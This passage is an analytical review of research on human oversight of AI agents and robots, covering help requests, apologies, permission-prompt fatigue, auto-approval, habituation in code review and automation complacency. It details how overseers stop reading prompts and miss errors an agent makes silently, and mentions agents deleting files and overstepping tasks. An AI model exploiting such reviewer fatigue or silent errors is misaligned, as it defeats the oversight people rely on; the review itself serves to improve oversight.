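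The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot, which sometimes asked for help, and 69 with the robot that never asked (p = 0.0007). Average scores on a trust questionnaire were 44 before the experiment, 50.7 after working with the trust-aware robot, and 44.9 after working with the other (p = 0.034 for the difference between the robots). Trust stayed about the same with the robot that never asked and seems to have risen with the one that sometimes did, though the rise from the starting level narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

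Because the rival robot never asked for help, the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from asking at the right moments or from asking at all. A third version that asked equally often, but on randomly chosen hard trials, would have separated the two. The questionnaire may also have favoured the robot that asked. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will do each of 14 things, including "provide feedback", "provide appropriate information" and "communicate with people". A robot that asks for help could score higher on those items without seeming any more dependable.

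The higher score is not evidence of better supervision. Supervisors had to decide whether to step in before each attempt, and failures were random, so they had no way to spot the attempts that would go wrong. The task therefore can't measure how often supervisors catch failures. On average, stepping in lowered the team's score by 1.25 points on a hard trial and 2.79 on an easy one. The best strategy was never to intervene unless asked, which supervisors could do without watching the robot between requests. The developer in the earlier example, by contrast, can read the command that would delete the backups and see that it is wrong.

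### When the supervisor has other work to do

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised a robot on one screen while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball on another. They rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every trial, which is a more direct measurement than the hidden state. The average rating was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help, 6.6 after it failed and 6.17 after the supervisor stepped in.

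The researchers fitted a rule to these ratings in which trust after a trial equals 0.92 times the trust before it, plus an amount that depends on what happened. A help request added 0.52 on a hard trial and 0.26 on an easy one. Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude from these positive amounts that asking can repair and increase trust. But because trust also loses 8% of its value on every trial, a request raises it only if it was below 6.5 before a hard trial or below 3.25 before an easy one. Someone who starts at 7 would fall to 6.96 (0.92 × 7 + 0.52) after a request on a hard trial and to 6.70 after one on an easy trial. A success on a hard trial would take the same person to 7.22, and a failure to 6.01.

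The rule is consistent with the idea that asking looks better on hard steps than on easy ones, but the raw averages show the reverse. Ratings averaged 6.98 after requests on hard steps and 7.3 after requests on easy ones. The experiment contained only about 33 requests on easy steps, so neither pattern is strong evidence. In both experiments, asking lowered trust much less than failing did.

Requests also affected how supervisors divided their attention. In three of four comparisons, the fitted model estimates that people tracked the ball about two percentage points better when the robot asked for help than when it worked alone. Mangalindan and Srivastava explain that supervisors have to keep glancing at a robot working alone, whereas a robot that has asked for help stands still, so they can finish the other job before turning to it.

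With the second job, people stepped in on 9.5% of occasions, compared with 17.3% in an early version of the first study, where they only had to watch the robot. The researchers attributed this to divided attention. It may well mean less careful monitoring, but people who stepped in less again scored more points, so the experiment can't show how much harm less careful monitoring would do when failures are preventable. A new asking policy was tested on only five people, too few to add much. The median score was 65.75, against 57 for a robot that never asked, with 16 interruptions against 23.

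### Owning up after a failure

A robot can also admit its limits after it has failed. Shill, Hakim and Dey (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*, had 94 people ask a small humanoid robot ten easy questions, such as how many sides a triangle has. The researchers programmed the robot to get some of them wrong and to apologise each time. 84% of participants said they trusted it more when it acknowledged its mistakes, although trust fell when mistakes were frequent.

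That is weak evidence for apologising. The robot apologised after every mistake, so we don't know how the same people would have rated it if it had made the mistakes and carried on. More than half of the participants had never interacted with a robot before, and some may simply have enjoyed it. The reported figures are also odd, because the paper gives 32.3% as the share who thought the robot reliable beforehand. No whole number of people out of 94 produces that percentage, though 10 out of 31 does. Participants also already knew the answers, so they could see the robot's mistakes without its admissions. An admission is much more useful when the supervisor would otherwise have missed the error.

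In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), thirty people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on a building site. In one, the robot fetched bricks for them, and in the other it went to count the bricks left in storage. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

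Naderi and colleagues used the same 14-item questionnaire as the shelf-picking experiment and examined which items recovered. Most of the regained trust came from items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly. That fits, since an apology reveals little about whether the robot can count bricks, and it strengthens the suspicion that the shelf-picking robot gained some of its extra trust just by communicating. The researchers also recorded whether people would give the robot the job again, which is closer to behaviour than a rating is.

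A robot's manner can raise trust even when the robot has no failure to make up for. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) compared two versions of a talking robot that helped people investigate a fictional theft. Participants had five minutes to identify the culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions, then ten minutes to work out a location from technical logs. One version responded to signs of hesitation or frustration with encouragement and unprompted guidance. The other answered questions and otherwise only checked in briefly.

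People trusted the responsive robot more, according to a 21-item questionnaire, as long as spoken communication worked reasonably well. They did not solve the tasks any more accurately. This was a pilot study, and dropouts and scheduling prevented the researchers from assigning people to the two versions entirely at random. But if the result holds up, a robot can gain trust by seeming attentive without improving the team's performance. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes a planned experiment that will compare plain and humorous apologies after a box-sorting error, using only ratings as outcome measures.

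### Questions from robots that are learning

A robot that is still learning has a reason to ask questions, so its ignorance should count against it less. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people use coloured paper shapes to teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle on top of any square. In one session the robot never asked questions. In the others it asked for a particular example after every turn, only when it was no longer learning much from the teacher's own examples, or only when the teacher invited questions.

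The questions helped the robot learn. When it asked none, only six of the 24 teachers conveyed the concept exactly. Results were significantly better in all three sessions with questions. Teachers also thought the robot was more intelligent when it asked questions. After each session, they estimated what percentage of future examples it would get right. Their estimates were too high when it had asked no questions and too low when it had, but the low estimates were closer to the truth.

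This is some of the best evidence that requests can improve calibration, because the researchers could compare each estimate with the robot's real accuracy. But the session without questions always came first, so teachers may have become better judges with practice. The robot also learned concepts perfectly more often in the sessions with questions, and in those cases people could not overestimate it, because no estimate can exceed 100%.

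Cakmak and colleagues also found that some teachers checked the robot's questions. The robot could ask to swap only one shape at a time, so it sometimes asked about a useless example on the way to a useful one. Several teachers grew suspicious and, instead of answering, tested the robot on its own question and found that it already knew the answer. One doubted that it was "asking for the right examples". When the robot asked only occasionally, most of the questions that people declined to answer were useless. But teachers also kept teaching after the robot had learned the concept, so the questions saved no significant time.

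When the robot asked questions constantly, however, one teacher found the session very easy "because I didn't have to think", and others felt that they had become peripheral. When teachers had to choose between a robot that decided when to ask and one that waited to be invited, two thirds preferred the one that waited.

The kind of question a robot asks affects how clever it seems. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach a robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink by moving its arm. Simon then asked three kinds of scripted question. It performed a movement and asked if that was right, asked the teacher to demonstrate the skill from a new starting position, or asked about a general rule, such as whether it could pour from different heights. Thirteen people ranked the questions about rules as the smartest, and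 11 ranked the requests for a demonstration as the least smart.

Of the three kinds of question, those demonstration requests are the closest to a request for help, because the teacher has to do the work. Teachers took 24 seconds on average to answer them, compared with 7 for questions about rules and 3 for questions that needed only a simple verdict. The researchers had scripted everything, so the robot only looked less capable when it asked for a demonstration. Each kind of question also came with a different skill, which may have influenced the rankings. The study recorded answer times and opinions of the questions but did not measure trust.

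A question that is useful to the robot can also make it look confused. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) notes that when a robot shows a person several behaviours and asks which one they prefer, onlookers often find the most informative questions arbitrary and misleading. It proposes that the robot choose somewhat less informative questions that also reveal what it has learned so far. A supervisor could then judge the robot's competence from what it asks, instead of guessing from the fact that it asked.

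### Asking passers-by for a favour

Sometimes a robot's limits are obvious, so people learn nothing new about its abilities when it asks for help. The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University deliver things around an office building but have no arms, so they need someone to press the lift buttons. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) surveyed 50 people about when they would be willing to leave their offices to help. They answered as potential helpers, not supervisors, and the survey recorded only what they said they would do.

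People's willingness to help the robot again depended partly on whether it had really needed them. If they had walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% were willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if someone who could have pressed the button had turned up in the meantime. Most of them (83%) would still have helped again eventually. How often the robot had asked that week and how recently it had last asked also significantly affected their willingness. But a robot that asks too rarely may be unable to finish its tasks, as Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out in their work on office robots.

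## Do people review less carefully the more often they are asked?

An office worker who is tired of pressing lift buttons for a robot can refuse, but a developer who is tired of permission prompts is more likely to say yes, because that dismisses the prompt and lets the agent continue. An agent that asks too often might therefore have all its requests approved with very little review.

Anthropic published the biggest test of this so far in August 2026. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command planted in the experiment. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

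### The planted-command experiment

Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, and after 50 more prompts the rate was only 12 percentage points higher. Fatigue within the session therefore can't explain most of the approvals, though testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "yes".

Anthropic doesn't report the size of the late group, but the overall rate limits it. If testers in the middle of a session caught between 5% and 17%, the late group was at most about 28% of the total, or 300 people, who would have made about 15 catches. With those numbers, the true late rate would almost certainly be below 9%, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall unless the late group was much smaller than 300.

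A more serious problem is that the early and late testers were different people. Each tester saw a single planted command, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to insert it. If it appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared. If the vendor picked the moment at random, this problem mostly goes away.

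The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. A developer working on a live customer database would presumably read more closely. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result as part of its case for replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had a commercial interest in showing that human review works poorly.

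The published figures also don't show whether the testers got worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or just became more willing to approve, because Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmless commands they refused early and late in the session. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands at first. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, their sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.93 to 0.24, which is not far from guessing. But if they refused only 0.5% by then, their d′ was still 0.93 and they had only become more willing to approve.

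People can catch far more threats when they expect them. In the browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over 40,000 plays, they missed about a third of all threats but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to erase the whole disk, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of theirs.

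The game warned its players about threats, and roughly 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous. They were also volunteers, and many were probably interested in security. Still, the game shows that spotting a blatantly destructive command takes only a few seconds, so most of Anthropic's testers probably didn't read theirs at all. The players' alertness also led them to block a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

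### Five explanations for the decline

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps appearing without consequence. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which people looked at repeated images of security warnings and ordinary software. Activity in the visual parts of the brain kept falling over all six repetitions, while activity rose in a network that neuroscientists associate with mind-wandering. The experiment measured brain responses to pictures, and the participants had no decisions to make.

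*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain imaging with a field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings less and less over three weeks. According to a Fox School of Business article about the research, also titled *Tuning out security warnings*, only 55% of those who saw static warnings were still behaving safely at the end, compared with nearly 80% of those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. A new colour or animation in a warning doesn't make an app more dangerous, so a considered judgement about risk can't easily explain the gap.

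Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, concludes that people who tune out everyday notifications also respond less to security warnings, and that this can happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. If so, some of Anthropic's testers may have been habituated before they saw their first prompt.

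People may also learn that a signal is usually wrong, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton interrupted people's work with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were genuine. If 1 permission prompt in 100 were dangerous, a developer who treated prompts this way would examine about 1 in 100.

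In hospitals, the same problem is called alarm fatigue. For a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that 87% of the alarms in intensive care, and 99% of those on an ordinary ward, required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next one. But false alarms don't always have this effect. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined collision alerts at five American air traffic control centres in 2009. Nearly half the alerts were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts seemed no less responsive. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, which may help them tell a false alert from a real one.

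People can miss things because they are rare, even when they are looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments with simulated baggage X-rays suggested that rarity mainly makes people more willing to answer "nothing there" and hardly affects their ability to see the target. This low-prevalence effect would make developers approve more of everything, so they should catch fewer problems but also make fewer needless refusals.

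The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection that comes with time spent watching. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and then their performance levelled off. The comparison with permission prompts is loose, because a prompt stops the agent until someone answers it, while the clock hand jumped whether or not anyone was watching.

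Finally, people may have good reason not to read. Suppose that reading a command takes 20 seconds, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful reader would catch 80% of those. Reading pays for itself only if a dangerous command would cost more than

20 seconds ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours of work. By that reckoning, a developer who could restore a deleted folder in an hour shouldn't bother to read. One who might lose a shop's customer records should. There is a catch, though, because the developer spends the 20 seconds but the shop and its customers may bear most of the loss. Skipping the prompt can make sense for the developer and still be a bad bargain for everyone else.

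Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in 2023 in five experiments, where a total of 731 people worked through mazes with help from an AI. People followed the AI's wrong answers less often when checking was easy relative to doing the task, or when a correct answer paid more. Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose from a bad command, so by this account they had little reason to take even a quick look.

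The five explanations predict different things about when checking should decline and recover:

| Explanation | Checking falls with | Checking should recover if |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The number of similar prompts | The prompts look different |
| False alarms | The share of prompts that turn out not to matter | The system asks only when it has good reason |
| Low prevalence | The rarity of dangerous commands | Dangerous commands become more common |
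| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | The overseer takes a break |
| Rational neglect | The cost of reading compared with the expected harm | The stakes rise or reading gets easier |

Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effects of repetition, time spent and learning how harmless the commands usually were, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts had more of all three. An experimenter could separate them by, for example, giving some testers a break after 40 prompts or paying others for every dangerous command they stopped.

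The vigilance decrement can't explain the low catch rate early in the session, because it takes time to build up. Habituation could explain it only if the testers had already become used to other prompts, which is plausible for professionals. Rational neglect and an expectation that dangerous commands are rare could both operate from the first prompt. The later decline fits habituation or a growing belief that the prompts never matter, but it is hard to conclude more from the published figures.

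### Does asking less often help?

If repeated requests wear people down, asking less often should make them review more carefully. Yan (2026) reports a relevant independent experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set it. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

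One group approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group received only ten requests, including all seven oversteps, because an AI model had already let through eight harmless actions. A third group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then received 10.9 requests on average.

The people who answered 18 requests blocked 59.6% of the oversteps, and those who answered ten blocked 53.9%. Yan didn't test that difference, and it is well within the margin of error of the study's other comparisons, but there is no sign that fewer requests led to better decisions. People may have decided more slowly when they had fewer requests, since dividing the total time by the number of requests gives about 12 seconds per request for the group with ten and 8 seconds for the group with 18. Some of that gap is probably because the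 model had removed the easiest cases.

The low-prevalence explanation also doesn't easily account for this result. Oversteps made up 39% of requests in one group and 70% in the other, so by that explanation people in the second group should have been more likely to object. Perhaps the effect is weak when bad requests are common in both groups, as they were here, though they are far rarer in real use.

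The people who wrote rules did worst. The share of oversteps they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), though they had fewer requests to deal with. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. In an exploratory check, Yan found 56 cases where someone had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action but had a rule that led it to ask. In 24 of those cases, the person approved the action.

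Yan can't say why the rule-writers approved more. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was much the same without them. The experiment is a poor test of fatigue, since it lasted about 11 minutes and nobody answered more than 18 requests, but it suggests that cutting requests from 18 to 10 isn't enough to make people careful.

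Checking more may not help much if people check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent's work. They ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some than on others. An overseer who is interrupted less might have time to run more tests and inspect more output, yet still miss the same errors.

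Asking less also means that some dangerous actions go ahead without review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this trade-off with a simulated reviewer who tires as requests pile up, and finds that more requests help up to a point and then do harm. The reviewer's fatigue is an assumption, and the model uses 125 example actions and AI personas in place of people. The paper describes a study with real reviewers as the obvious next step.

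Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of when asking less often might improve oversight. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, and the overseer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly, the overseer catches 11% overall. An agent that asked only 20 times might keep the catch rate at 17%, but its 20 requests would have to include about 65% of the dangerous actions to match the 11%. In a much longer session, where the overseer catches close to 5% overall, they would have to include only about 30%. So asking less often could improve oversight even if the agent is fairly bad at picking out the risky actions, provided that the number of requests caused the decline.

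### What happens over months of use?

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company later put the figure at 97%. The increase could mean people had stopped reading the prompts, but the agent and its users were also changing over that period, and a better agent would propose fewer commands worth refusing. People can still say no, since they reject 39% of the agent's plans.

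Many users have also arranged to be asked less. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking allows it to do almost anything Python can do, including deleting files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

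If these rules had automatically approved only routine commands, the prompts people still saw would have been riskier on average, and a careful reviewer would have refused more of them. Refusals fell instead, but this is only mild evidence against careful review, because a rule as broad as "any Python program" also approves risky commands.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

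Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. If the same share of Anthropic's testers had done so, far more than 13.6% of them should have stopped a clearly dangerous command. The samples differ, and people may be more careful at work than in a paid test, but people also tend to overstate their own diligence. For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues think the share who admit to growing less careful is probably an underestimate.

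The survey also supports the idea that people ration their attention sensibly. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. But this strategy fails for developers who have stopped looking at prompts altogether, because they have to look at a prompt to notice that it is unusual or dangerous.

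*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that the actions had been approved automatically in 80 of them (28%). The paper attributes the use of automatic approval to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise face. The 28% is close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with checks switched off. This comparison is crude, since the reports may involve different tools, but it gives no reason to think that automatic approval is much more dangerous than manual approval. We would expect this result if people usually approved prompts with little review.

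AI agents submit finished code changes, known as pull requests, to shared software projects, and human reviewers decide whether to accept them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these changes over seven months, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

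Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-earned trust does. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to have larger drops in comments (a correlation of −0.56).

But the number of comments is not a good measure of how closely people read, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something wrong. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would approve more of it and comment less. The correlation has the same weakness, since a review that approves a change will usually contain fewer complaints than one that rejects it.

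Two other findings help to rule out simpler explanations. The changes didn't get smaller over the seven months, and reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Between January and June 2025, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while the rate for agents' changes rose. But better code from the agents would also produce this pattern, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure its quality directly. They also found that experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the data can't fully separate experience from date.

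*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, as a sign of growing acquiescence. This measure has the same ambiguity, because disagreement should also fall when the agent improves. A decline is a warning sign only if the agent's error rate hasn't fallen as well, and someone has to measure that separately.

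### Active monitoring or complacency?

Anthropic takes a more optimistic view of its experienced users. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the source of the figures on automatic approval, found that the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those who had reached 750. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, stops to ask something or is interrupted.

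Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the data as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing, although it lists approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

The switch to automatic approval would by itself cause some increase in interruptions. A new user can refuse a command at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, while an experienced user who has turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting. But for this to explain the whole rise, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and only 1% in the rest, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else probably changed as well.

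Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than closer monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also last longer, and a ten-minute turn offers more opportunities to interrupt than a 45-second one, even if the user watches no more closely. Interruptions per minute of agent work would be a better measure of monitoring, but Anthropic reports them per turn.

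People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the person already had enough help to continue alone. If the mix is the same for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or give it context in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but they still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

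Some of the trend may also reflect which users stay. Anyone who has completed 750 sessions since September 2025, when the data begin, is a very heavy user and may have favored automatic approval from the start. New users started with manual approval because it was the default at the time, so some of the later change is just people adjusting their settings.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reasonably takes this as a sign that the agent deserved more independence. But the number of interventions can fall because the agent improves, or rise because the work is harder or suits the agent less well, so it doesn't measure how attentive people are.

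Claude Code also stops to ask questions of its own, separately from permission prompts. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. An experienced user who has turned off permission prompts may therefore still answer many questions, mostly about what they want rather than whether a command is safe.

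Users who approve an agent's actions automatically aren't necessarily complacent. Someone who does this but tests the finished code may catch more of the agent's mistakes than someone who clicks through 50 prompts. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to oversee this way because people can run and review it before release. Automatic approval would be riskier with an agent that sends emails or moves money, even if the user is just as attentive, because there is less to inspect afterwards.

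## What do overseers assume while the system is not asking?

An overseer may assume that the work is going well when the agent isn't asking for feedback. That is reasonable if the agent usually asks before it makes a mistake. But its silence is much weaker evidence of that if it makes most of its mistakes without asking, and the overseer has few ways to find out about those mistakes.

### What silence is worth

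Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and would get 100 (10%) of them wrong if nobody intervened. It asks its overseer for feedback on 80 of those 100 steps and, needlessly, on 45 of the 900 it would get right. Of the 875 steps it doesn't ask about, 20 (2.3%) are wrong.

Now suppose the agent asks about only 30% of the steps it would get wrong. It is then silent on 925 steps, and 70 of them (7.6%) are wrong. In general, the chance that a silent step is wrong is

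e(1 − h) ÷ [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)],

where e is the agent's error rate, h is the share of wrong steps it asks about, and f is the share of right steps it asks about. If the agent asked at random, h and f would be equal and silent steps would be wrong 10% of the time, just like all the others. Its silence would then tell the overseer nothing.

The difference between 2.3% and 7.6% can change whether the overseer should check silent steps. If a check always finds the error, checking the first agent's silent steps is worthwhile when missing an error is worse than doing 44 checks. For the second agent, the threshold is only 13 checks. If missing an error is as bad as doing 30 checks, the overseer should check all of the second agent's silent steps and none of the first's. An overseer who mistakes the second agent for the first will check none of its silent steps and miss 70 errors.

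Overseers can easily make this mistake because requests alone give them little information about the steps on which an agent is silent. The agent that asks about 30% of its errors makes a request on 7.5% of steps, and 40% of its requests concern a real problem. An agent that gets only 3.3% of its steps wrong and asks about 80% of those errors could also make a request on 7.5% of steps, with 36% of its requests concerning a real problem. An overseer who looked only at requests could hardly tell these two agents apart, yet the first is wrong on 7.6% of its silent steps and the second on 0.7%.

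To tell the two agents apart, the overseer has to check some of the steps where the agent didn't ask for feedback. A random sample of 40 such steps would contain at least one error about 96% of the time with the worse agent and 25% of the time with the better one. Checking a sample helps only if the overseer can recognise an error.

### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

Research on alarms deals with the same problem, since a silent alarm implies that nothing is wrong. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance (responding when the system signals) from reliance (not checking when it doesn't). His experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) hinted that people might trust a warning system in two separate ways, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) developed the idea.

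If people responded ideally, false alarms would lower only their compliance with alarms, and misses would lower only their reliance on the system when it is silent. An agent's needless questions would then make its overseer take its questions less seriously, but wouldn't affect how closely the overseer watched the work it did without asking.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for readings outside a permitted range, which took some mental arithmetic. There were 40 bad readings in 80 trials. One group had no help, and the others had an automated aid that alerted them when it detected a bad reading. One aid was perfect, another caught all 40 but also raised 32 false alarms, and a third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of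 the 40. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

The misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed bad readings kept looking at the gauge, so they tracked the ball less well than students with the perfect aid. But when their aid did alert them, they responded just as fast (0.37 seconds, against 0.41 with the perfect aid).

Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also had the highest average tracking error, even while the aid was silent. Watching the gauge during silence was wasted effort, since this aid never missed anything.

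Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as error-prone, though they also consider other explanations, such as the number of interruptions. The experiment had about eight students per group, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance. A 2009 experiment by Rice, in which people searched aerial photographs for weapons, did find such an effect. Each kind of error mainly affected the matching response but also had a smaller effect on the other. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they flew simulated drones. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the participants' gaze towards the instruments that the aid was monitoring and away from their other tasks.

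Overseers might therefore look more closely at the steps where an agent doesn't ask if it also asks many needless questions. But that wouldn't necessarily improve oversight. The students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at telling good readings from bad ones (d′ = 2.04) than those with no aid (d′ = 3.03), even though the aid caught every bad reading.

The students with the unreliable silent aid did surprisingly well, catching 95% of the readings it missed. But they knew the aid missed things, it missed as many as four out of five, and the screen flashed red or green after every trial to show whether they were right. A developer gets no such feedback from a coding agent. If the agent makes a mistake without asking, the developer may take it for a successful step and not find out for weeks.

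### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on people who watch a mostly silent system. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

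After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. So detection seems to decline only when the system's reliability is constant and people have other tasks to do.

Later work has emphasised high reliability more than steadiness. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, cites evidence that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when they don't explain their behaviour. It also cites a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use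 of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate routine work and leave people to supervise it, but doing that work was how those people kept the skills they need when the automation fails. An agent that asks for help only with hard steps makes this problem worse, because its overseers get one difficult question after another without the routine practice that would have helped them answer. Without that practice, they are also less able to judge the steps the agent doesn't ask about. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one user of AI tools said that their "coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

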